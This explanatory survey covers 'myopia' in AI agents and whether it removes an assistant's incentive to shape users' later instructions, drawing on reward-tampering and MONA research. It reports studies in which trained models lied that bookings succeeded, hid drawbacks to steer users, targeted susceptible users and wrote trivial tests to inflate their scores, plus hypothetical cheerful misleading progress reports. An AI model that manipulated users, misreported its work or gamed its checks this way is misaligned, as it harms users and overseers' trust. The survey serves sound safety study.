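# Varieties of Myopia in AI Agents and Which of Them Remove the Incentive to Shape a User's Later Instructions

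## What does it mean for an AI agent to be myopic?

A myopic agent gives weight only to some near part of the consequences of its actions. Some AI safety researchers would like to build such agents because of a problem with assistants that carry out a series of instructions for the same user. An assistant that aims to satisfy instructions, and looks far enough ahead, could do better by steering the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. This incentive might disappear if the assistant gave no weight to how later instructions turn out. Whether it does depends on exactly what the assistant ignores, and researchers have given at least six different answers under the name "myopia".

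For the purposes of this literature, an agent "cares about" an outcome if a difference in that outcome could change which action the agent picks. The phrase doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

### Reward, return and discounting

Most definitions of myopia use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. OpenAI's teaching page *Key Concepts in RL* defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. In a chat assistant, the policy is a neural network that takes the conversation so far and outputs probabilities for what to write next. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The return is the total of those rewards over time, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

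The total need not count every reward equally. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, define the discounted return as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. One of the chapter's exercises has five rewards, −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, and a discount factor of 0.5. The return is then −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125, which makes 2. With a factor of 1 the same rewards add up to 12. With a factor of 0 everything after the first term vanishes and the return is −1.

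Suppose the agent has an alternative that gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1 at any discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.5 accepts the early loss and collects the later rewards, while an agent with a factor of 0 takes the 1. The choice flips at a factor of just under 0.4. Sutton and Barto call the agent with a zero factor "myopic", since it is "concerned only with maximizing immediate rewards". They point out that such an agent loses no reward in a world where each action affects only the reward that directly follows it. It can lose a good deal of reward where actions also change what becomes possible later.

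An agent with any discount factor above zero still gives later rewards some weight. At 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its value, so a large enough reward at that distance can still change the agent's decision. The agent ignores later rewards, however large, only when the factor is zero.

### Steps, episodes and instructions

What counts as "near" depends on how we divide the interaction. In one conversation, for example, a user asks an assistant for a table of last year's household spending. The assistant asks which bank accounts to include, the user names two, and the assistant produces the table. The user notices that the rent is missing, and the assistant adds it. The user then asks for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, the assistant writes one, and the conversation ends.

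A step is one action by the agent, after which a reward can follow. Sutton and Barto stress that steps need not be fixed intervals of time and can be any successive stages of deciding and acting. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) treat dialogue as a reinforcement learning problem in which the action is the next word or sentence and the reward is the user's satisfaction. If each word is a step, the conversation about the spending table has hundreds of steps. A whole response is a more convenient step for studying influence on a user, because the user reads and reacts to whole responses, and the conversation has four of them.

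An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up reward and assigns credit. In Sutton and Barto's examples, such as plays of a game and trips through a maze, each run ends in a reset and the next begins independently of how the last one went. Conversations have no such natural boundary, so the developer chooses one. The developer could treat the whole conversation as one episode of four steps, the table and the letter as separate episodes, or a month of the same user's conversations as one long episode. The transcript might look the same in all three cases, but the choice determines which later scores training credits to an earlier response.

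An instruction is one request from the user, however many steps it takes. This conversation contains two instructions. The table takes three responses and the letter takes one. An instruction need not correspond to a single episode. For example, "tell me every Friday what I have spent" spans many conversations and may span many episodes.

Suppose the assistant is about to write the second response, which is the first version of the table. With per-step myopia, it cares only about the score of that response. With per-instruction myopia, it cares about whether the user ends up with the right table, so the later correction matters to it but the letter doesn't. With per-episode myopia, where the episode is the whole conversation, it also cares about the letter.

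### Where the term came from

Economists used the word "myopia" long before AI researchers did. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) applied it to consumers who do plan many periods ahead, but overlook that their own preferences will have changed by the time the later periods arrive.

Evan Hubinger gave an early AI safety definition of myopia in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (August 2019). Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Hubinger defined a myopic agent as one concerned only with "how best to answer the single question" put to it, and not with long-term consequences. Building such an agent was meant to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal afterwards. Hubinger argued that a myopic agent would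 gain nothing from cooperating now and defecting later, but added that myopia alone would not make a system acceptable.

That short definition contains two limits, one on the unit of work ("the single question") and one on the span of time ("long-term consequences"). Hubinger also proposed implementing myopia as a "stop gradient", which is a third kind of limit. A gradient is the calculation that shows how to change the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score, and engineers can block that calculation along one path while leaving the others open. By analogy, Hubinger's agent would search for good actions through only some of the paths in its model of the world. The three limits roughly coincide for a system that answers one isolated question and then stops, but they differ once the same user returns the next day or a single task runs for a week.

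In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski reported that Hubinger said "myopia", Scott Garrabrant said "stop-gradients", and he himself privately used "directionality" for what seemed to be the same phenomenon. Directionality need not involve delay, and it is easiest to see in belief. When a map disagrees with the territory, a sensible person corrects the map, not the territory, although changing either would remove the mismatch.

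A few weeks later, in *Defining Myopia* (2019), Demski proposed formal definitions and acknowledged having used "myopia" both for a broad cluster of ideas and, more narrowly, for choosing each output to maximise the next reward. A commenter complained that they still had no idea what the term meant. Demski replied that it had served as a "focusing object" and that any definition so far, including Demski's own, was probably too hasty.

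Demski's 2019 definitions separated agents that count only the very next reward from agents that count every reward in the same episode. The difference matters in *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), which describes a training scheme in which one model predicts what a person will finally believe about a question and a second model supplies arguments that shift the prediction. If the second model maximizes its total reward over the whole exchange, it can get more reward by releasing its information in small pieces, whereas a model that maximizes only its reward for the present step should reveal at once everything that moves the prediction in its favor. The scheme needs what Hubinger called per-step myopia. Hubinger distinguished this from per-episode myopia, under which a model may plan within one exchange but not across exchanges.

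By 2021 the term had broadened further. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) treated agents with a zero discount as "time-limited myopic", one instance of a broader class. The *Myopia* index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, lists an August 2021 post that presents lonely causal decision theory as a myopic decision theory. An agent that follows this theory reasons as if its present action could not affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones, so the restriction is in its beliefs about cause and effect.

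The general definition has since loosened. According to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for AI safety researchers, an editor replaced Hubinger's sentence with a description of short-sightedness in planning generally. In LessWrong's current text, a perfectly myopic agent optimises solely "for the current query or task". A query may take one response and a task may take months, so that wording fits both per-step and per-instruction myopia. The per-instruction reading has become natural for assistants. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes current training as applying to the last instruction the system received.

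### Training and cognition, reward and utility

"Myopic" can describe a training procedure or the system it produces. Training is myopic when it reinforces each action only by rewards that arrive soon. Cognition is myopic when the trained system ignores what comes later when making decisions. Xu and Hubinger use "myopia" only for cognition. They think myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that it is unclear what myopic cognition consists of. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) describes one way myopic training could produce a non-myopic model. The model may simulate people, who plan ahead, and adopt their planning along with the rest of their behaviour. Anyone can therefore check in the training code whether the developers set the discount factor to zero, but the claim that the assistant gives no weight to next week is about a neural network and needs separate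 evidence.

The same gap exists between what training rewards and what the trained agent pursues. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik calls the first "reward" and the second "utility", and begins with the example of evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who were good at replicating, yet few people pursue replication as such. Mikulik notes that donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular if they did.

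Mikulik then imagines an agent that learns to solve mazes. Training rewards it for reaching the exit, and in every training maze the exit door happens to be red. A tester moves the agent to new mazes with blue exit doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exit, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might head quickly and skilfully for a red object. In the last case, it is competent at something other than what training rewarded. This can happen because the policy does not use the reward when it chooses an action. Training uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, and several different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely to mean whatever goal the system has, and leaves open whether a given system has one at all, since even a highly optimised object, such as a bottle cap, may pursue nothing.

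Together, the two distinctions mean that an agent can be myopic about a goal nobody intended, because a short horizon doesn't determine what the goal is. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about present reward presses it. An agent whose goal is to leave the button alone does not, yet it may be just as myopic, because its goal also concerns only the present moment. They also observe that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so one cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is myopic without already knowing something about its goal.

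### What a myopic agent can still do

An agent that is myopic in this sense can still be very capable. Commenting on Hubinger's 2019 post, Demski pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if it could and if doing so served its goal in the remaining half second.

A myopic agent can still remember the past. Demski distinguishes not looking ahead from not remembering the past, and gives sequential prediction as an example of the first without the second. A program that forecasts each next item in a series may use every item it has seen, while aiming only to get the next one right. It would not make today's forecast less accurate to make tomorrow's easier.

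A myopic agent can also reason about the future. The predicting model in Hubinger's market-making scheme has to work out what a person will believe at the end of a long argument, though its only objective is to make its present prediction accurate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes agents that "myopically optimize" for a prediction of long-run value, so the quantity they maximise now is an estimate of what happens much later. An assistant whose grader asks "will this advice still look good in five years?" must think five years ahead to earn a good grade today. The assistant is still myopic because it would do nothing to improve the outcome in five years if its grade stayed the same.

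Myopia therefore limits either what the agent gives weight to or what it treats as affected by its action, and the six variants place this limit differently. Five of them describe an agent, while zero-discount training describes a training procedure.

| Variant | Definition | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step myopia | The agent cares only about the reward or score of its present step | Time |
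| Per-episode myopia | The agent cares about everything within the present episode and nothing after it | Time, up to a boundary that the training set-up fixes |
| Per-instruction myopia | The agent cares only about satisfying the instruction it is now carrying out | A unit of work, however long it takes |
| Zero-discount training | Training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward | Time, in the training signal only |
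| Partial agency | The agent optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others, near or far | A channel of influence |
| Lonely causal decision theory | The agent treats other agents' decisions, and its own later ones, as unaffected by its present action | A belief about what the action can change |

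## Why would an agent that satisfies instructions try to change the instructions it gets?

An assistant's answers affect what its user asks for next, so a far-sighted assistant can gain by steering the user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose the developers trained this assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It then does best by ignoring her original instruction and supporting her when she orders fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

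### Four worked cases

In the following cases, a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the agent satisfies an instruction. The numbers are invented, and we assume the agent knows them.

Case 1 is about easier later instructions. The user with the household accounts asks why they overspent last year. A plain answer explains that rent and food rose faster than their income, and it scores 0.9. The user then asks for a monthly plan to fix this, which is hard, and the assistant's plan scores only 0.5. A steering answer blames a few forgotten subscriptions instead. It is a worse explanation and scores 0.8, but the user next asks for a list of subscriptions to cancel, and the list scores 1.0. With a discount factor of γ, the two answers are worth

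plain: 0.9 + 0.5γ

steering: 0.8 + 1.0γ

Steering loses the agent 0.1 now and gains it 0.5 one step later, so it gives a higher total whenever 0.5γ > 0.1, or γ > 0.2. Without discounting, the total is 1.8 with steering and 1.4 without it.

In case 2, the agent narrows the current instruction. The user asks for a forecast of next year's spending in every category. If the agent attempts this as given, it scores 0.6. It could instead first ask a leading question, such as "Wouldn't a single total be more useful?" The user then settles for the total, which scores 1.0. If the question earns nothing and the total arrives one step later, the agent prefers to ask whenever its discount factor is above 0.6.

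In Case 3, the user may withdraw the instruction. The user asks the assistant to sort five years of bank statements, which takes a week. The job scores 0.9 if the assistant finishes it and 0 if the user calls it off, which has a 30% chance of happening. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The assistant can spend some of its effort on cheerful progress reports that leave out the problems. This lowers the score by 0.05 whether or not the user calls off the job, but it cuts the chance of withdrawal to 10%. The expected score rises to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.05, or 0.76. The reports would raise the expected score with any deduction below 0.18.

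Case 4 is the same as case 1, except that the user likes hearing about forgotten subscriptions, so the steering answer scores 0.95 instead of 0.8. Its present score is now higher than the plain answer's 0.9, so even an agent with a discount factor of zero gives it. The steering answer still makes the next request easier, but that effect plays no part in this agent's choice.

| Case | Without the influence | With the influence |
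|---|---|---|
| 1. Easier later instructions | 0.9 now, then 0.5 | 0.8 now, then 1.0 |
| 2. Narrowing the current instruction | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3. Preventing withdrawal | 0.63 expected | 0.76 expected |
| 4. By-product | 0.9 now, then 0.5 | 0.95 now, then 1.0 |

### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to state the difference between cases 1 and 4 exactly. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for the utility the agent maximises, and a third for everything else. The diagram for case 1 has two branches:

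response → present score

response → next request → next score

Both scores count towards the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can change its utility through that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The lower branch is such a path, so the agent may have a control incentive over the next request.

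To test whether the agent has a control incentive over the next request, we ask whether its expected utility would differ if its decision could affect that request separately from everything else it affects. In case 1 without discounting, the best choice is the steering answer, with a total score of 1.8. If that answer kept its present score of 0.8 but the user made the request that would have followed the plain answer, the total would drop to 1.3, so the agent has a control incentive. If the discount factor is zero, the agent's utility doesn't include the next score, so changing the next request makes no difference. The agent in case 4 with a zero discount therefore has no control incentive over the next request, although it gives the steering answer.

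When the discount factor is small, this test can find a control incentive that the agent doesn't act on. At 0.1, the plain answer in case 1 is worth 0.95 and the steering answer 0.90, so the agent answers plainly. But keeping the plain answer's present score and substituting the easier request would raise the total to 1.0, so the agent still has a control incentive. It doesn't steer because the only steering answer available lowers its present score too much. If it found a subtler one that scored 0.88 now, it would give that, since the total would be 0.98. The threshold of 0.2 therefore depends on how good the agent is at steering, whereas a discount factor of zero removes the control incentive.

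In case 2 the agent has a control incentive over what the user's current request is, and in case 3 it has one over whether the user withdraws that request. Both paths end at the score for the current instruction.

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and anyone who draws the diagram must already know what causes what. The proofs also cover only a single decision. Since a conversation contains several, applying the test requires either fixing how the agent will act later or treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

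Everitt and colleagues also show how a designer might remove the path from a user's opinions to a system's reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets reward when the user clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has a control incentive over opinions. It might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked had earlier posts not influenced them.

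### Incentive, effect and duty

Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of their definition. If every optimal policy changes the user's opinions but the agent's utility doesn't depend on those opinions, the agent has no control incentive over them. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. In one of their examples, an agent's only objective is to act at random. If its actions happen to change the user, that counts as an incentive under their definition and as a side effect under the narrower one. The two definitions also disagree about case 4 at a zero discount.

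Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because an influence can do harm whether or not it helps the agent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead trains the agent only on the effects its action has along chosen causal paths, so that the agent has no control incentive over a "delicate" part of the world even though the environment still offers one. Carroll and colleagues object that this assumes accidental influence is milder than deliberate influence, and that the simulated recommender in that same work suggests the assumption fails in many real settings. The objection is a good one, but it concerns how much harm remains once the control incentive has gone. We need the narrower definition to find out what a kind of myopia removes, because it separates influence that benefits the agent from influence that merely happens.

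Agents probably often influence a user's later instructions without having an incentive to do so. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, just as people's choice of media reflects what they have already seen. A harmful pattern can develop even when the user and the system are both pursuing reasonable goals.

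An agent with no control incentive over a user's later requests has no reason to change them, but also no reason to protect them. A duty to leave the user's preferences alone would limit how much the agent changes them, whatever its incentives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one such limit, "bounded influence", which caps both the total shift in a person's preferences and the largest shift in a single step, measured against a baseline. The paper treats preference change as natural and objects to large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially when they leave the person worse off.

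A stricter duty to keep preferences exactly as they are could also give an agent an incentive to control the user. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person enjoys only delivering plates, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that maximises the person's original preferences has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in the pot. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

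### How the incentive depends on the horizon

The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues study it with a model in which the user's way of scoring can change, including through the system's actions. In their main example, the system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob at first gives 10 for doing nothing and −100 for a conspiracy theory. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives −100 for doing nothing and 100 for a conspiracy theory. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100, or 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if its horizon is three steps or more.

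They also prove a more general result for settings where the user can change only once, irreversibly, and the outcome of each action is certain. If the system could earn a higher average reward per step after the change than the best it could earn without it, then changing the user becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss from making the change.

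Earlier work disagreed about whether the horizon should be as short as possible. Krueger and colleagues, for instance, wanted to keep systems myopic, while others gave examples of harmful influence at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating the effects of a short horizon. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for other influence, as with Bob. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the user distrust later recommendations, so clickbait is optimal for a system that looks one step ahead but not worthwhile for one that looks further. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

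A longer horizon does not necessarily strengthen the incentive to influence the user. In one of their constructed examples, the system cannot change the user at a horizon of one step. Changing the user is possible but not optimal from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and again not optimal from sixteen onwards. They conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence, which they define broadly.

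A system's real horizon can also be longer than it looks. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses one video at a time but scores each by its predicted effect on how long the user will watch in the whole session, including later videos. If the developers keep retraining the predictor on fresh data, and its estimates are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would have found. An assistant graded on each response by a forecast of the user's later satisfaction could acquire the incentive of case 1 in the same way.

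### What models learn from user approval

The most direct experimental evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its responses from 1 to 10. In each round, they reinforced the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and trained against the lowest-rated sixteenth, to simulate thumbs up and thumbs down. They wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

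In one setting, the user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see this and tends to give a low rating if the assistant admits it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. This resembles case 2, and it is also case 3 in reverse, since the score improves if the user gives up the request. However, the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made the tactic easier to find.

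Another setting comes closer to case 1. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as online gambling, and may do so between the assistant's two responses. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to better ratings so reliably. The experiment still shows that a model can learn, even in a two-turn conversation, to change what a user does next to raise its later score.

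They also tested whether the model could single out susceptible users. In simulated therapy conversations, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging drinking, theft and similar behaviour. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by an arbitrary cue, such as preferring red to blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) often showed no change.

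The therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so the model had no later request to shape. It learned to win approval for its current response, as in case 4. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training at that length was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what a better long-horizon method would produce.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports related problems with a chatbot in production. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would keep chatting, but decided that neither prediction was safe to optimise directly. Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.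 The prediction that a user will keep chatting is also a score given now for something the user does later, like the recommender's forecast of watching time.

A measure of satisfaction can also count a dropped request as a satisfied one. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model shops for simulated users and learns from their reactions. Some users respond to a failure by thanking the assistant warmly and leaving. In three of five runs, the system that judged these reactions counted one to three of these farewells as successes on the first night. Those runs scored between 0 and 3 from then on, while the other two reached 55 and 57. An agent scored by such a judge could do well by getting users to give up politely, though the experiment wasn't about influence.

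### Effects on real users

Studies of people show that assistants can affect users, but not that any assistant had a control incentive. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant. People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted throughout, even though the assistants kept no memory between conversations. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

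The researchers set each assistant's style with written instructions, so the assistants gained nothing by attracting future requests. Together, the two results look like case 4, where the response that people like now also changes where they take their next problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that sycophancy made people rate responses more highly and say they were more likely to return, while making them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

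Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead a user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of even the most common kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, used them almost unchanged and returned at once for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The data can't show whether the assistant caused the dependence or dependent users sought out the assistant, but they suggest that training on thumbs-up would, at least sometimes, reward the responses that accompany dependence.

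### Good advice also changes what people ask for

A good tutor changes what a pupil asks next, and a good doctor may spare a patient many later questions. The numbers in case 1 could describe a tutor as well as a manipulator. A tutor who makes a pupil attempt the problem first may annoy them and score 0.8, but the pupil learns something that makes the next question easier to answer. Case 2 can be innocent too. When the assistant asked which bank accounts to include in the spending table, it also narrowed the request before attempting it, and the user was better off.

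Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Most people would judge Diana's trainer more kindly than the system that converts Bob, yet the actions, scores and transitions are the same. A rule based only on these must treat the two alike. This includes rules based on discount factors or control incentives, so removing the agent's incentive to make later requests easier to satisfy also removes its incentive to do so by teaching the user.

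Telling the two apart requires a further standard. Sharma and colleagues ask whether the user's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgements are their own and whether their actions fit their values. By this standard, a change in behaviour, or even a lost skill, is not harmful in itself. Carroll and colleagues try a test that avoids such judgements, permitting influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing. Bob would object before his conversion and Diana would object while tired, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes in both stories.

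## What does per-step myopia rule out, and what does it cost?

An agent with per-step myopia picks whichever action scores best at the present step. If s is the agent's situation and r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in it, the agent chooses

a* = argmaxₐ r(s, a)

where argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes what follows largest". A far-sighted agent would add the expected scores of later steps to r(s, a) before comparing its options.

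### The four cases

Suppose each step is one whole response, scored on that response alone. In case 1, the plain explanation of the overspending scores 0.9 and the one that blames forgotten subscriptions scores 0.8, so the agent gives the plain one. It has no control incentive over what the user asks next.

In case 2, the leading question earns nothing at its own step and an attempt at the full forecast earns 0.6, so the agent attempts the forecast. But a sensible question like "Which bank accounts should I include?" also earns nothing at its own step. If graders reward only finished work, a strictly myopic agent never asks any question. It can still narrow the request within a single response. Suppose it gives only the total, adds a paragraph on why forecasts by category are unreliable, and the user finds this convincing enough to score it 0.7. This is more than the 0.6 for attempting the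 full forecast, and the agent has changed what the user wants without looking past the present step.

The bank statements in case 3 take a week and many steps. The agent would lose only later scores from a withdrawal, so it gains nothing by preventing one. It writes an honest report if the grader takes the 0.05 deduction off the score for the report. If the deduction comes off the score for the finished job instead, the agent is indifferent between reports and might write an honest or a cheerful one.

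Case 4 stays as it was, since 0.95 for the steering answer beats 0.9 for the plain one.

### Tokens and late scores

These results depend on what counts as a step. Chatbots produce text in tokens, which are pieces of about a word each. If each token were a separate step, the scores in case 4 would arrive only after the last token, so they could not influence the agent's choice of any earlier token. The agent could then plan neither a flattering answer nor a sound one. If the developers instead scored each token by how good the finished answer was likely to be, the agent would again be choosing between 0.95 and 0.9. Per-token myopia therefore either removes the incentive to flatter along with the agent's competence, or leaves that incentive in place.

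The choice between tokens and longer stretches makes no difference when a model only predicts a fixed text. The usual penalty for a passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, and the true next-token probabilities minimise each of those separately. Making one prediction worse therefore can't improve a later one, provided the predictions don't change the text.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) count a step as finished when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. In plain conversation, the agent receives neither while it is writing an answer, so the whole answer is one step. They advise making steps as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately, but well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. By this definition, an assistant that spends an hour reading web pages and sending emails before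 it reports back has taken many steps. If its developers score only the final report and let that score reinforce everything the assistant did in that hour, it can learn to plan across all those steps.

The answer also changes if the score arrives late. Suppose a grader waits until the assistant has answered the user's next request, and then gives the first response the average of the two scores. In case 1 this gives

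plain: (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7

steering: (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9

An agent that optimizes only the score of its present step still has an incentive to steer the user's next request if that score depends on the request. In the causal diagram, a path then runs from the response through the next request to the present score. Such an incentive can arise even when grading waits only for the user's next message. If the score depends on whether that message sounds pleased, the agent has a control incentive over it.

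The delay itself does no harm. A grader could spend a month studying one response, as long as nothing the user does during that month affects the grade.

### Foresight from an overseer

An assistant that never asks a question or prepares for later work would be of little use. Farquhar, Varma and their colleagues at Google DeepMind propose to keep the myopic objective and add a forward-looking score to it. They call the method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses

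a* = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model. When the assistant asks which bank accounts to include, an overseer can see that the question will prevent a wrong table and approve of it at once. Chatbot training in which people rate single responses already has roughly this form.

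In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah separate two ways training can make an agent take account of the future. One is through the reward, when whoever sets it rewards actions that seem likely to be useful later. The other is through optimisation, when training passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the second, which can find plans nobody would have thought of, including bad ones. MONA uses only the first, so the agent has an incentive to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

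Per-step myopia is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The hack is multi-step when it requires a combination of at least two steps. Case 1 is an example, since the steering answer increases the agent's reward only in combination with the easy list that follows.

Farquhar and colleagues use the control incentives of the previous section to prove what their method removes. When an ordinary agent takes an action, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one over the state that its action directly produces, over the immediate reward and over the approval, but over nothing later. The proof follows the arrows. In both diagrams a chain runs

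action → next state → later states → later rewards

but the later rewards count only towards the ordinary agent's utility.

Under per-step myopia, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. If the user is the rater, the agent has a reason to influence the user's opinion of the current response.

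The result also depends on what counts as the state an action directly produces. In a comment on the blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and prevents silly mistakes. The advice seems sound when the action is a click and the result is a web page. But when the action is a message to a user, the immediate result is the user's reply, which may contain the next instruction. To keep the agent from gaining by shaping that reply, the overseer would have to decide on its approval before seeing it.

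Third, whether MONA prevents steering depends on what the overseer approves of. Suppose the overseer in case 1 correctly predicts how satisfied the user will be with the next answer and gives that number as approval. The agent then compares the same totals as a far-sighted agent that doesn't discount, so it steers. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the value of acting optimally from then on, the MONA agent does as well by the original reward as the best far-sighted agent. They offer this as proof that their method can in principle find the best policy for any task. But where the original reward is the user's total satisfaction over many instructions, the best policy may be to steer. The overseer therefore has to withhold approval for making later requests easier, and MONA removes only the influence that the overseer doesn't foresee or doesn't approve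 of.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the closest experiment to our question, which has no user, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then writes a program, and its main score is the share of its own tests that the program passes. A frozen copy of the model also scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. One problem is to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten correct tests could all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "True" would pass them.

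Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with two methods, ten times each, using the same scores. In ordinary training, the score for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. With MONA, only the score for the tests reinforced that choice. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced the habit. The ordinary agents learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them. Their measured scores were high, but they did badly on separate, better tests that they hadn't written. The MONA agents had lower measured scores but did better on the separate tests.

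Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it tried.

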